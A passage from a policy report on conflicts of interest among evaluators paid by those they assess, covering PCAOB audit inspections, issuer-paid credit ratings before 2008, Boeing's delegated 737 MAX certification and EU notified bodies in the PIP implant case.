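EY attributes its result to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. Another possible explanation is that the PCAOB has become more lenient. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the board, but the Senate removed the provision. The SEC, which appoints the board and approves its budget, then replaced four of the five members. According to JD Supra's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB*, the new chair, Logothetis, is a retired EY auditor. The board's 2026 budget fell by 9.4 per cent to $362.1 million.

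CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) gives reasons to doubt the firms' improved results. Their combined deficiency rate fell from 20 to 8 per cent in a year, when the earlier trend pointed to 14 or 17. The essay puts the odds of so large a fall by chance at one in 14,000. The four final reports were also dated up to nine weeks apart, whereas the previous year's all had the same date. Firms can contest draft findings in secret, first before the board and then before the SEC. The essay suggests that some may have done so successfully, though it acknowledges that this is speculation.

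The calculation rules out luck only if inspectors chose audits in the same way in both years. They choose largely by risk, so a change in selection could also change the rate. The 8 per cent rate also looks less unusual when compared with earlier years. The Big Four's rate was 12 per cent in 2020 and 16 per cent in 2021 before it rose to 26, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (2025). Inspectors were already seeing fewer flaws in September 2025, months before the new chair took office, as Bloomberg Law's *Major Audit Flaws Drop in Early Inspections From US Regulator* (2025) reported.

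Canada offers a rough comparison. Its audit regulator, the Canadian Public Accountability Board (CPAB), found significant problems in 34 per cent of files in 2023, 24 per cent in 2024 and 23 per cent in 2025 (CPAB, 2026). Canadian audits improved as well, but not in the year the American rate fell most. On this evidence, some of the American improvement is probably real, though nobody outside the process can tell how much.

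The PCAOB and SEC brought 39 actions against auditors in 2025, a third fewer than in 2024, and penalties fell by 66 per cent to $17.9 million, according to The Brattle Group's *Brattle Report Finds Auditor Enforcement Fell Sharply in 2025 Amid Leadership Turnover* (2026). The PCAOB imposed 98 per cent of its penalties that year before its previous chair resigned that July. In August 2026 it announced plans to close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). In November it reorganised its enforcement staff into five specialist units (Bramwell, 2026, *PCAOB Creates Five Units Within Enforcement Division*), though this does not necessarily mean more cases.

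Logothetis also wants inspectors to spend less time on individual files and more on each firm's quality control, meaning its procedures for assigning staff, consulting experts and catching mistakes. He blames Andersen's failure on its quality control, and a review of Andersen's procedures could have shown that partners were free to overrule the experts. But a firm can have good procedures on paper and ignore them for an important client, which inspectors find out by reading that client's file.

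### Can a paid auditor be independent?

Don Moore, whose experiments found bias even among advisers on fixed fees, has called it "laughably implausible" that the current system allows truly independent audits. The Project On Government Oversight agrees and considers having a regulator, stock exchange or insurer assign the auditors. Little in the research contradicts Moore if he means that payment by the client always creates pressure, and inspection does not remove that pressure.

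Inspection can, however, offset some of the pressure that comes from being hired by the client. Lamoreaux's comparison suggests that auditors who face inspection give clients more bad news, so hired auditors are not all equally compromised and measures short of central assignment can help. The inspection studies compare hired auditors who face inspection with hired auditors who do not. They are not evidence against central assignment, because none of them includes auditors chosen by someone other than the client.

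In 2024 the PCAOB adopted a rule requiring the largest audit firms to appoint at least one outsider to examine their judgments about their own quality control. The outsider could not be a partner or employee of the firm, or have any other relationship that would interfere with independent judgment. In September 2026, before the rule took effect, the board voted to drop it. According to Ho, in *PCAOB scales back quality control standard following audit firm criticism*, Logothetis argued that the reviewer would have reason to protect the relationship instead of challenging the firm, because the firm would choose, pay, evaluate and possibly remove the reviewer.

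His argument applies equally to the audit firms and their clients. He acknowledged that a real safeguard would need independent control over the reviewer's appointment, pay and removal, but said this would be difficult to arrange for private firms. Members of the PCAOB's investor advisory group wanted to keep the reviewer, partly because private equity funds are buying into audit firms and may add to the commercial pressure on them. George Botic, the only board member who had served before the overhaul, would have kept the requirement for the five firms with more than 500 listed clients. Vien's *PCAOB approves modernized inspections* reports that the SEC approved the changes on 2 November 2026.

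## Credit ratings paid for by the issuer

Investors paid for credit ratings until about 1970, and borrowers have paid for most of them since. Researchers can therefore compare ratings under both arrangements, which they cannot do with audits of company accounts.

### From investors' manuals to legal requirements

A credit rating is an agency's opinion on how likely a borrower, known as the issuer, is to repay a debt such as a bond. Standard & Poor's (S&P) grades run from AAA, the best, through AA, A and BBB to lower grades known as "junk". Most grades are divided into finer steps called notches. *Opening Statement of Senator Carl Levin* (2010) puts the historical expected loss at less than 0.05 per cent on AAA investments and less than 1 per cent on BBB investments. An agency makes a forecast from the issuer's accounts rather than auditing them, and years may pass before anyone can tell whether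 the forecast was good.

John Moody began rating American railway bonds in 1909 and sold his ratings to investors in printed manuals. His company started charging issuers in 1970, and S&P did the same for corporate bonds in 1974. One explanation for the change is that photocopiers let investors share the manuals without paying. Another is that the Penn Central railway's default in 1970 frightened lenders, which gave sound borrowers a reason to pay for a good rating.

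A few small agencies still sell ratings to subscribers. They work mostly from public data and statistical models because issuers do not give them confidential information, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Credit Rating Agencies and Their Regulation* (2010). Issuer payment has kept spreading. In 2011 the SEC found that seven of its ten registered agencies relied mainly on payment from issuers, and that two of the other three were moving toward the same model (Hamilton 2011).

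Ratings have had legal force since at least 1936, when American bank regulators barred banks from holding bonds rated speculative in recognised rating manuals. In 1975 the SEC began to designate certain agencies as nationally recognised statistical rating organisations, and used their ratings to decide how much capital stockbrokers had to hold. Later rules also tied banks' capital requirements to ratings and barred savings institutions from owning junk bonds. Some pension funds faced similar limits.

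These rules made a high rating valuable even to a buyer who did not believe it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bank must hold $8 of capital against $100 of BBB bonds but only $1.60 against $100 of AAA bonds, and that each dollar of capital costs it 10 cents a year more than a borrowed dollar. The AAA label then saves the bank 64 cents a year on every $100. A bank that thinks a bond deserves BBB would still accept up to 0.64 percentage points less interest if the bond is rated AAA. On a $1 billion issue, the AAA rating could save the issuer up to $6.4 million a year.

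The reputation argument for honest auditing works only if the people who rely on the verdict want it to be accurate, but some users of credit ratings gained from generous ones.

### Ratings shopping when every agency is honest

An issuer can ask several agencies for a preliminary opinion and publish only the highest rating. Suppose three agencies independently rate a complex bond, and each is equally likely to be one notch too low, correct, or one notch too high. No agency is biased, but the highest of the three ratings will be too high 70 per cent of the time (1 − (2/3)³) and too low only 4 per cent of the time, so on average it will be two-thirds of a notch too high.

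Suppose each agency rates a simple bond correctly 90 per cent of the time, and is otherwise equally likely to rate it one notch too high or one notch too low. The table gives the average error in the published rating.

| Agencies consulted | Simple bond | Complex bond |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0 | 0 |
| Two | 0.10 notches too high | 0.44 notches too high |
| Three | 0.14 notches too high | 0.67 notches too high |

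Skreta and Veldkamp used this reasoning in 2009 to explain why ratings became inflated so long after issuers had started paying for them. When bonds were simple, the agencies mostly agreed, so issuers had little to gain from shopping for ratings. Agencies were more likely to disagree about complex securities. In this model, adding agencies makes the bias worse.

The argument depends on investors taking the published rating at face value. If they knew the issuer had consulted three agencies, they could mark the rating down by two-thirds of a notch. But they usually saw only the ratings the issuer had bought.

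*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2009) adds agencies that may inflate ratings to win business. In its model, some investors trust whatever rating they see. Agencies inflate ratings more in a boom, when trusting investors are more common and a default is less likely to expose a bad rating. Because issuers can shop for ratings, two competing agencies are less efficient than a monopoly, provided agencies follow the same rating policy in both cases.

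Bolton and colleagues recommend making issuers pay before they see a rating and publishing every rating an agency produces. In the example above, investors would then see all three opinions, whose average is unbiased. But an agency known for strictness could lose the next deal, because the issuer would still choose which agencies to ask.

### The mortgage ratings that failed

In the years before 2008, investment banks pooled thousands of home loans and sold claims on the repayments, called tranches. The tranche with first claim on the money was the safest and was supposed to get the top rating, AAA. Banks also pooled lower-rated tranches from many deals into collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), and agencies rated much of this new debt AAA as well. The three largest agencies' revenue rose from under $3 billion in 2002 to over $6 billion in 2007, and most of the growth came from complex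 products like these.

When house prices stopped rising, many borrowers could not refinance their loans and fell behind on repayments. Moody's and S&P began downgrading hundreds of mortgage securities in July 2007. By early 2010, 93 per cent of the AAA subprime mortgage securities issued in 2006 had fallen to junk, along with 91 per cent of those from 2007. Benmelech and Dlugosz (2009), in *The Credit Rating Crisis*, counted 36,346 tranches downgraded by Moody's alone in 2007 and 2008, nearly a third of which had been rated AAA.

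Some of the securities downgraded to junk later repaid most of what they owed, but the downgrades themselves caused damage because many holders had to sell or find more capital. Senate investigators called the downgrades "the immediate trigger for the financial crisis" (Insurance Journal, 2011). By early 2009, financial institutions had written down more than half a trillion dollars, including over $200 billion linked to severely downgraded CDOs, according to NBER's *The Credit Rating Crisis*.

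The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2010) lists many internal messages that show how competition affected the agencies' standards. In August 2004, S&P staff arranged to discuss changing their criteria for one type of CDO "because of the ongoing threat of losing deals". In March 2005, an S&P employee complained that a better mortgage model could have come out months earlier if staff had not had to "massage" the figures for some risky types of loan to protect the agency's market share. In 2006, another employee described colleagues' dependence on their biggest clients as "a kind of Stockholm syndrome".

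Investigators selected these messages, and some contain evidence against capture. One S&P employee warned in June 2005 that bending the criteria to win a deal put the whole company at risk, an example of DeAngelo's reputation argument. In another exchange, a Merrill Lynch banker accepted higher fees on the understanding that Moody's would seek a "middle ground" on the ratings, but Levin acknowledged that Moody's had told the bank its analysis did not depend on fees.

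Honest error also played a part, because the agencies had little data on how the newer kinds of mortgage would perform and their models were wrong. But they were slow to correct old ratings even after they had improved the models. In July 2006, S&P adopted a model that required 40 per cent more protection against losses for BBB subprime securities, but it did not retest those it had already rated. Levin says this was because retesting would have led to downgrades and angered issuers.

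Selective publication probably explains only part of the inflation. According to a Moody's message from October 2007, the agency's share of CDO deals was 94 per cent, down from over 98 per cent in earlier quarters. If Moody's rated nearly every deal, few issuers could have been hiding an unfavourable rating from it. This evidence fits better with agencies lowering their standards for fear of being left out. Benmelech and Dlugosz did find that CDO tranches rated by a single agency were more likely to be downgraded, but they treat this as only suggestive evidence of ratings shopping.

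### What happened when the payer changed

The most direct test of whether issuer payment affects ratings comes from the years when Moody's charged issuers and S&P still charged investors. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's until S&P also began charging issuers in 1974. They then rose, and the difference disappeared. The rise was concentrated in bonds that were likely to bring S&P higher fees or had weaker credit, where S&P had more reason to please the issuer.

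Using Moody's as a benchmark helps rule out changes in the economy or the bonds as explanations, since these should have affected both agencies' ratings. But S&P switched only once, and it may have changed its methods in other ways at the same time. The study also shows that S&P became more generous, which doesn't necessarily mean its ratings became less accurate.

Becker and Milbourn, in *Reputation and competition*, studied the growth of Fitch, the third large agency, which also charged issuers. Where Fitch gained market share, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings, and their ratings became worse at predicting defaults and matched bond prices less closely. Similarly, the New York garages passed more cars when they had more competitors. Fitch may have grown fastest in industries that were becoming harder to rate, so the comparison is not conclusive, but it gives little support to the idea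 that more agencies would solve the problem.

Competition from an agency paid by investors seems to improve the ratings that issuers pay for. A 2014 study by Han Xia found that S&P's ratings became more responsive to changes in credit risk after Egan-Jones, a small agency that sold its ratings to investors, began to cover the same companies. But Egan-Jones chose which companies to cover, and it may have chosen ones that investors were already worried about. Investors' attention could have improved S&P's ratings of those companies even without Egan-Jones.

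Having investors pay for ratings also creates problems. An investor who plans to buy a bond gains from a low rating, because it makes the bond cheaper, while one who already owns it gains from a high rating. Investors also prefer to let someone else pay for a rating that everyone can copy. In Skreta and Veldkamp's model, having investors commission ratings would reduce the bias but could leave too few buyers to keep the agencies in business.

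Defenders of issuer payment point out that corporate bond ratings held up far better in the crisis, even though issuers paid for those too. This is good evidence that payment alone did not cause the failure. Agencies had decades of records on corporate defaults, and a company cannot easily rearrange its business to get a higher rating, whereas a bank designing a CDO could swap the loans or resize the tranches until the model gave the rating the bank wanted.

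The incentive was also stronger in structured finance. A company may sell bonds only occasionally, but a few investment banks brought the agencies a steady flow of deals, so each bank was a much more valuable client. Corporate ratings were also affected. Jiang and colleagues found the effect of issuer payment in corporate bonds, and Enron and WorldCom kept high ratings until days before they went bankrupt.

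### The Franken amendment

In May 2010, the Senate voted 64 to 35 for a proposal by Senator Al Franken to stop issuers of structured products from choosing which agency gave the first rating. The issuer would have applied to a new board, overseen by the SEC and made up mostly of investors. The board would have assigned an approved agency, for example by lottery or rotation, and could have taken past accuracy into account. The issuer would still have paid for the rating, and could have bought more from agencies of its choice. Gujarat now assigns pollution auditors in a similar way.

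Congress replaced the proposal with a study in the final Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform law of July 2010. Section 939F required the SEC to study the idea and then create an assignment system "as it determines is necessary or appropriate", which let the SEC decide whether any system was needed. If the SEC created one, it had to use Franken's system unless it found a better alternative.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, found seven alternative ways to pay rating agencies, none of them in use. In one, issuers pay a board that picks agencies at random. In another, large investors own an agency, and every issuer must buy one rating from that agency and another from an agency of its choice. GAO's *Credit Rating Agencies* (2012) also analysed the letters sent to the SEC. Some supported Franken's system, but slightly more opposed every alternative.

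The SEC staff's study, published in December 2012, set out the costs and benefits of three options: central assignment, wider access to deal information for agencies the issuer had not hired, and other methods of payment. Its main recommendation, according to the law firm Orrick, was a public discussion, which the SEC held in May 2013.

The Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association (SIFMA), which represents banks, securities firms and asset managers, argued against assignment in *SEC Credit Ratings Roundtable, Supplemental Comments* (2013). It said that agencies would lobby the board for business, that board members could have financial interests, and that politicians might put pressure on them. It predicted that investors who wanted a particular agency would still demand its rating, so issuers would often pay twice. SIFMA also objected that government assignment would give ratings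 official approval just as another part of Dodd-Frank was trying to remove them from federal rules. The Structured Finance Association (SFA), another trade group, later repeated several of these arguments and warned that a small board's judgment would replace that of many different investors (SFA, 2021).

The industry had an obvious interest in keeping its choice of agency, and some of these objections are weak. A lottery among approved agencies would leave little to lobby for except a place on the list. A second rating costs money, but it would give investors a rating from an agency the issuer had not picked, which is the purpose of the reform.

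SIFMA's objections about official approval and rewards for accuracy are harder to answer. If a lottery guarantees every approved agency a share of the work, an agency gains little from being accurate. The board could give more work to agencies with better records, but those records take a long time to build. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in 1,000 securities rated AAA by an accurate agency defaults within five years, compared with five in 1,000 for a lenient agency. If each agency rates 500 securities, the lenient one has an 8 per cent chance of no defaults after five years, while the accurate one has a 39 per cent chance of at least one. Real agencies would be harder to compare, because defaults cluster in recessions and even securities with inflated ratings seldom default in a boom.

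Assigning an agency to give the first rating would not have removed all of the issuer's influence either. The agency could still want the bank's corporate business, or hope to sell it an additional rating on the next deal.

The SEC did not adopt an assignment system. The law did not require it to, the comments were divided, and some people who had designed alternatives told GAO they saw little point in developing them further. SEC's *Background Information* (2019) shows that an SEC advisory committee discussed the subject again in November 2019, using GAO's list of seven models. According to PolicyRisk, the study requirement was still in the United States Code in April 2026.

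### Settlements and the rules today

In 2015 S&P agreed to pay $1.375 billion to settle claims by the Justice Department, 19 states and the District of Columbia over its mortgage and CDO ratings. Moody's agreed to settle similar claims for $864 million in 2017. Neither admitted breaking the law. Together the two payments equaled a little over a third of the three largest agencies' 2007 revenue. The settlements came eight to ten years after the downgrades began.

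Dodd-Frank was also meant to make rating agencies easier to sue. One change exposed them to liability as experts if an issuer included their ratings in the official documents for a public bond sale. In July 2010 the agencies refused to allow this, and sales of asset-backed bonds stalled because SEC rules required those documents to disclose the ratings. Within days the SEC let issuers leave the ratings out, so this change had little effect.

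Other reforms lasted, including a requirement that federal agencies remove references to credit ratings from their rules. This makes a high rating less valuable to a buyer who does not believe it, but SIFMA points out that state laws and private investment guidelines still refer to ratings. In 2014 the SEC adopted rules that keep sales staff out of rating decisions and require rating agencies to publish their performance in a standard form. The SEC examines every registered rating agency each year, but by law it cannot regulate the substance of ratings or the methods behind them.

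Issuers of structured products must also share the information they give to a hired agency with other registered agencies, which can then publish their own ratings. These ratings could serve as a check on the hired agency's rating, but nobody has to pay for them. In 2013 the European Union went further by requiring two agencies to rate each structured product. For products built from other structured products, issuers must also change agencies after four years, with exemptions for small agencies. In both systems, the issuer still chooses and pays the agencies it hires.

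## Aircraft certification by the manufacturer's own staff

An American aircraft manufacturer can get much of its safety approval from its own employees. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorises some of them to decide on its behalf whether a design or a finished aircraft meets the rules. More than 1,000 people at Boeing do this work. After two of Boeing's new 737 MAX jets crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, investigators examined how a dangerous flight-control system had passed certification.

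### From individual designees to company units

A new aircraft model needs a type certificate, which confirms that the design complies with the safety rules. The manufacturer needs a production certificate to build it in quantity, and each finished aircraft needs an airworthiness certificate. At every stage the manufacturer supplies evidence, such as calculations and test results. The FAA can decide for itself whether the evidence is good enough or delegate the decision.

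Congress has allowed delegation since the 1920s. For decades regulators appointed individual designees and supervised each one. Some were consultants hired by manufacturers, as in the hired-evaluator model, and others were the manufacturers' own engineers. In 2005 the FAA introduced a broader system, Organization Designation Authorization (ODA). Under ODA it authorises a company, and the company selects and manages the employees in its ODA unit. Boeing received its authorisation in 2009. A unit member acting for the FAA is legally separate from the company and must act independently of it, according to the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, an expert panel's 2024 report on Boeing.

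The unit member still depends on the company far more than an outside auditor does. An auditor can earn income from many clients, but a unit member's whole salary comes from one company, which also decides on promotions, assignments and layoffs. Even an outside evaluator working inside an AI company is employed by a different organization. The unit member may also have to reject the work of close colleagues.

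Manufacturers have a strong reason to want accurate certification decisions, since a crash can cost them billions of dollars. A driver whose car pollutes heavily has no comparable reason to want an honest smog test. But managers answer for this year's costs and deadlines, and a design flaw may not cause an accident until much later.

### How MCAS passed certification

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tend to push its nose up when it flies at a steep angle. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, a surface on the tail. MCAS relied on one of the two sensors that measure the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes two flights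 on which that sensor failed. On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the jet crashed, 13 minutes after take-off. On Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, it activated four times in six minutes.

Boeing first designed MCAS for high-speed manoeuvres that airline pilots hardly ever perform. It activated only if the aircraft was flying at a steep angle and under high acceleration, and it could move the stabiliser by about 0.6 degrees at a time. In March 2016, after test flights, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, removed the acceleration condition and let it move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees. After these changes, one faulty sensor could cause MCAS to force the nose down shortly after take-off.

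Boeing had commercial reasons to avoid drawing attention to MCAS. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required pilots to train for the MAX in a simulator. In 2013 Boeing staff worried that calling MCAS a new function could lead to more certification work and training, so they planned to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system. One of the employees authorised to act for the FAA agreed to the plan.

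Boeing assumed that a pilot would react to an unwanted MCAS activation within about four seconds. In a 2012 simulator session, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds and judged the result catastrophic. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that several unit members knew about this test but none told the FAA.

The FAA at first kept the job of approving the safety assessment that covered MCAS, but later delegated that approval to Boeing's unit. When Boeing made MCAS more powerful, the FAA's test pilots knew about the change, but its main certification engineers and the staff who set training requirements did not. The training staff agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so most airline pilots did not know it existed. As a result, the people who knew most about the risk worked for Boeing, and many of the FAA staff who could have demanded a safer design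 did not know enough to do so.

### Delegation as a cause of the failure

Boeing surveyed its unit members in November 2016, a few months before the FAA certified the MAX. Of those who replied, 39 per cent said they had perceived potential undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. The House committee obtained the figures from a whistleblower. The survey covered Boeing's delegated work in general and did not measure how often pressure changed a decision.

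A panel set up by the FAA with regulators from Europe, China, Brazil and elsewhere published its findings in the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). Insurance Journal reported that the panel also found signs of "undue pressures" on unit members, and too few FAA specialists on the project. Roll Call's *Probe faults Boeing over 737 Max details given to FAA before certification* (2019) reported that Boeing had failed to brief regulators adequately about MCAS. The documents Boeing submitted did not assess MCAS as one complete system, so a reader would have had to work out the combined effect from separate analyses.

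The panel wrote that, with adequate FAA engagement, "the extent of delegation does not in itself compromise safety" (quoted in AVweb's *Review Panel*), and it did not conclude that the FAA should stop delegating. But it considered the FAA's engagement with MCAS inadequate. It believed that if FAA engineers had understood the system, they would probably have ordered a special review, which would probably have revealed how strongly MCAS could push the nose down.

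The Transportation Department's Inspector General found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, according to Insurance Journal's *Federal Aviation Safety Oversight Remains Weak, Vulnerable, Says Watchdog* (2021). So the fault lay partly in the process. The FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. In *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, the Inspector General also questioned whether the FAA could identify future high-risk problems at Boeing's unit. The FAA accepted all 14 of the report's recommendations.

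Another possible cause is the type of certificate Boeing requested. The MAX was the twelfth new version of a jet that the FAA first certified in 1967, so Boeing applied to amend the existing certificate, and the review concentrated on what had changed. The House committee's staff thought that fully reviewing the MAX as a new type might have revealed how MCAS affected the rest of the aircraft. The experts interviewed by a Transportation Department committee said a full review would not have produced a safer aircraft. Even in a full review, the FAA could have delegated the work on MCAS to Boeing.

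Democratic staff wrote the House report, which attributed the crashes partly to "regulatory capture" at the FAA. The committee's Republicans called the report partisan, according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But the international panel and the Inspector General, both outside Congress, also found that the FAA had understood too little about MCAS to check Boeing's work on it.

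### The 2020 reforms

In December 2020 the U.S. Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The act still let the FAA delegate certification work to employees paid by the manufacturer, but it gave the agency more control over who does the work and gave those employees more protection.

A company can still choose the members of its unit, but since 2022 the FAA has had to approve each new one. The Act also makes it illegal for supervisors at companies that build large aircraft to interfere with a unit member's decisions. Interference includes threats, harassment, and giving members other duties that conflict with the delegated work. Neither the company nor the FAA may stop unit members from talking directly to FAA staff, and the FAA has to assign them advisers from its own safety staff. A 2024 law added ethics training.

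If the failure of a safety-critical feature could be hazardous or catastrophic, the Act requires the FAA to check the manufacturer's assumptions about how people will respond before it delegates the remaining work, unless the task is routine. This rule would have required the FAA to examine the four-second assumption if it had recognised MCAS as critical. But the FAA depends heavily on the manufacturer's analysis to identify critical features. The Act therefore also requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command, and imposes penalties for hiding them.

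The right to contact the FAA directly is probably more useful than a general duty to be independent, because it lets an employee report bad news without going through a manager. However, it does not protect the employee from retaliation if the manager later influences their pay.

### What the expert panel found at Boeing

The Act also ordered an expert panel to review companies that hold these powers and build large passenger jets, which in practice meant Boeing. The panel interviewed more than 250 people at Boeing and the FAA and published its findings in February 2024. By then Boeing had separated the unit's management from its design engineers and appointed an ombudsperson to help members with their concerns.

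The FAA panel agreed that the reorganisation had reduced the opportunities for interference. But managers could still retaliate through salaries and through the rankings the company uses to choose whom to send home without pay when work is short. Some unit members reported that managers had changed their assignments without being asked. Some engineers still reported to their old supervisors despite the new organisation chart. A supervisor who influenced an engineer's pay could also take part in the yearly audit of that engineer's work for the FAA.

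Boeing gave the panel no measurements of whether its reforms were working. Executives also seemed to have little financial incentive to prioritise safety, since product safety accounted for only about 4 per cent of their annual bonus in 2022.

FAA staff described cases in which their managers made agreements with Boeing that overruled both the FAA's oversight team and Boeing's unit members, without consulting either group. Protecting unit members from Boeing does little good if FAA managers overrule them at Boeing's request.

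The panel's interviews show that these problems existed, but the panel did not report how often they occurred. Boeing's lawyers had briefed some employees before their interviews, which may have made them cautious. One panel member managed the FAA office that certifies Boeing's aircraft, but the panel still criticised the FAA. The FAA agreed with all 53 recommendations, 44 of which were for Boeing alone, according to the FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024).

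### The door-plug accident and the return of Boeing's authority

In January 2024 a panel covering an unused exit blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. Boeing factory workers had removed the panel for a repair and not put back the bolts that held it in place. The FAA limited production to 38 MAX jets a month, as AM 590 The Answer's *FAA restores Boeing's ability to certify Max jets for flight* reported. The agency later sought $3.1 million in fines for this and other alleged violations, according to Fortune (2025). The fines were far smaller than the price of a single jet, so the production limit was a much heavier penalty. In October 2025 the FAA raised the limit to 42 jets a month.

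In November 2019, the FAA took over from Boeing employees the task of issuing an airworthiness certificate for every new MAX, so its own inspectors had approved the Alaska Airlines jet. An inspector looking at a finished cabin cannot see bolts behind the wall, so replacing a company inspector with a government one at the last stage does little to catch such a defect. That inspection could not have exposed MCAS either, because MCAS was part of the approved design.

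In 2022 the FAA also took over issuing certificates for Boeing's 787, after a series of production defects. View from the Wing's *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX* reports that FAA officials tried to return this authority to Boeing in August 2023. According to the blog's account of an Inspector General's review, the problems found in 737 inspections were increasing at the time, and the decision on the 787 was based on only three inspections.

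The FAA moved more gradually after the Alaska accident. In May 2025 it renewed Boeing's overall authorisation for three years. From 29 September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued certificates for some MAX and 787 jets in alternate weeks. On 20 July 2026 Boeing regained the authority to issue all MAX and 787 certificates. Over the previous eight months, the two sets of inspectors had produced "comparable production quality findings", according to the FAA (2026). Boeing needs to improve factory quality and regain its regulators' trust to build and deliver more jets, as Claims Journal's *FAA Letting Boeing Resume Clearing 737, 787 Jets to Fly* (2026) points out.

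Having Boeing and FAA inspectors alternate weeks was a sensible way to compare them, because both worked on the same production lines. But the FAA gave no figures in its announcement, and Boeing's inspectors knew that their results would affect whether the company regained its authority. Both sets of inspectors could also have missed the same defects. The test would have been stronger if FAA staff had reinspected a random sample of the aircraft that Boeing had approved.

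The decision lets FAA inspectors spend more time on earlier stages of production, where they are more likely to find defects such as a missing bolt. It does not let Boeing approve new designs by itself.

### Could the regulator do the work itself?

Flying in the United States became extremely safe while the FAA delegated much of its certification work. Between February 2009 and January 2025, no American passenger airline had an accident that killed more than one person. This is good evidence that extensive delegation can coexist with a high level of safety, but weaker evidence that delegation contributed to it, because pilot training, air traffic control and accident investigation also matter, and many of the aircraft were European.

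The FAA would also struggle to replace the manufacturers' staff. View from the Wing puts the number of FAA certification engineers at roughly 400, compared with at least 40,000 engineers at Boeing. In March 2019 Daniel Elwell, then acting head of the FAA, told senators that doing all the delegated work would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. Elwell was defending his agency's methods, and his estimate assumed an end to all delegation. Taking back only the decisions on new and critical systems would cost much less.

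FAA employees can also miss problems or come under pressure. After a battery caught fire on a 787 in 2013, accident investigators found that Boeing's safety assessment had overlooked the most severe effects of such a fire and that the FAA had not noticed the omission in its review. When the FAA tested pilots' reactions to MCAS failures before letting the MAX fly again, Boeing "inappropriately influenced" the simulator tests, according to staff of the Senate Commerce Committee.

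Manufacturers can pay for certification without employing the people who make the final decision. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), for example, charges them fees under an EU regulation, but its own staff issue the type certificates.

| | Hired outside auditor | ODA unit member | EASA official |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the person or firm | The company | The company, with FAA approval | The regulator |
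| How the company pays | A fee to the auditor | A salary | A fee to the regulator |
| How the company can punish an unwelcome decision | By hiring someone else | Through pay, assignments or dismissal, though the law forbids it | It has no direct means |

The difference is smaller in practice than it looks in the table. EASA also approves manufacturers' design departments, where company engineers check compliance. It examines the riskiest parts of a design more closely than the rest, and approved companies can authorise minor changes themselves. EASA still depends on information from the manufacturer, and a large share of its work comes from a few big companies, above all Airbus.

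EASA also approved the MAX in 2017, relying largely on the FAA's work under an agreement to recognise each other's certificates. The crashes therefore cannot show whether a fee-funded regulator would have found the flaw in MCAS. Similar fees could help the FAA hire more engineers, but it would also have to keep them. The expert panel found experienced staff were leaving both Boeing's unit and the FAA office that supervised it.

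## Medical device certifiers in Europe and the PIP breast implants

EU officials certify aircraft themselves, but they leave pacemakers and hip implants to certifiers that the manufacturers choose and pay. Cohen (2012), in *Notified bodies*, contrasted this with the United States, where the FDA decides whether a company may sell a device. Among the cases in this field, the European system is closest to the hired-evaluator model. Its best-known failure, the PIP breast implants, led to a rare series of court rulings on what a hired certifier owes the public.

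### How a device gets its certificate

Each EU member state designates the certifiers it considers competent and notifies the European Commission of them, so they are called notified bodies. Most are private firms. The maker of a higher-risk device hires a notified body, which can be in any member state, to assess it. If the device passes, the maker can put the CE mark on it and sell it throughout the EU. Makers of low-risk devices apply the mark without any outside check.

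In *The Liability of Notified Bodies under the EU's New Approach*, Verbruggen and van Leeuwen trace this system to a 1980s legislative programme, under which EU law sets general safety requirements and private standards organisations write the technical details. They argue that the programme mainly aimed to help goods move freely between countries, and that protecting users came second.

Until 2021 the rules came from a 1993 directive. It required notified bodies to approve the manufacturer's quality system, examine the design file for the riskiest devices, and visit regularly to check that the manufacturer kept to the approved system. Much of this work was checking procedures and documents, so a notified body could do it without ever testing a device.

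### The substituted silicone

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants, hired the German certification company TÜV Rheinland in 1997. TÜV approved PIP's quality system that October and renewed its approval three times. The EU later moved breast implants into the highest risk class, and in 2004 TÜV also approved PIP's design file, which named a silicone gel from the American supplier Nusil. But criminal investigators found that PIP had been using an unapproved gel since October 2002, according to Cour de cassation (2023), a ruling by France's highest civil court. The substitute was a much cheaper industrial silicone. PIP put it in some implants and the approved gel in others, with no pattern that would let a woman know which she had received.

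Verbruggen and van Leeuwen count eight TÜV assessments at the factory between 1998 and 2008, all announced in advance. TÜV never physically inspected an implant. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses PIP* counts 13 visits up to January 2010, none of which found a violation.

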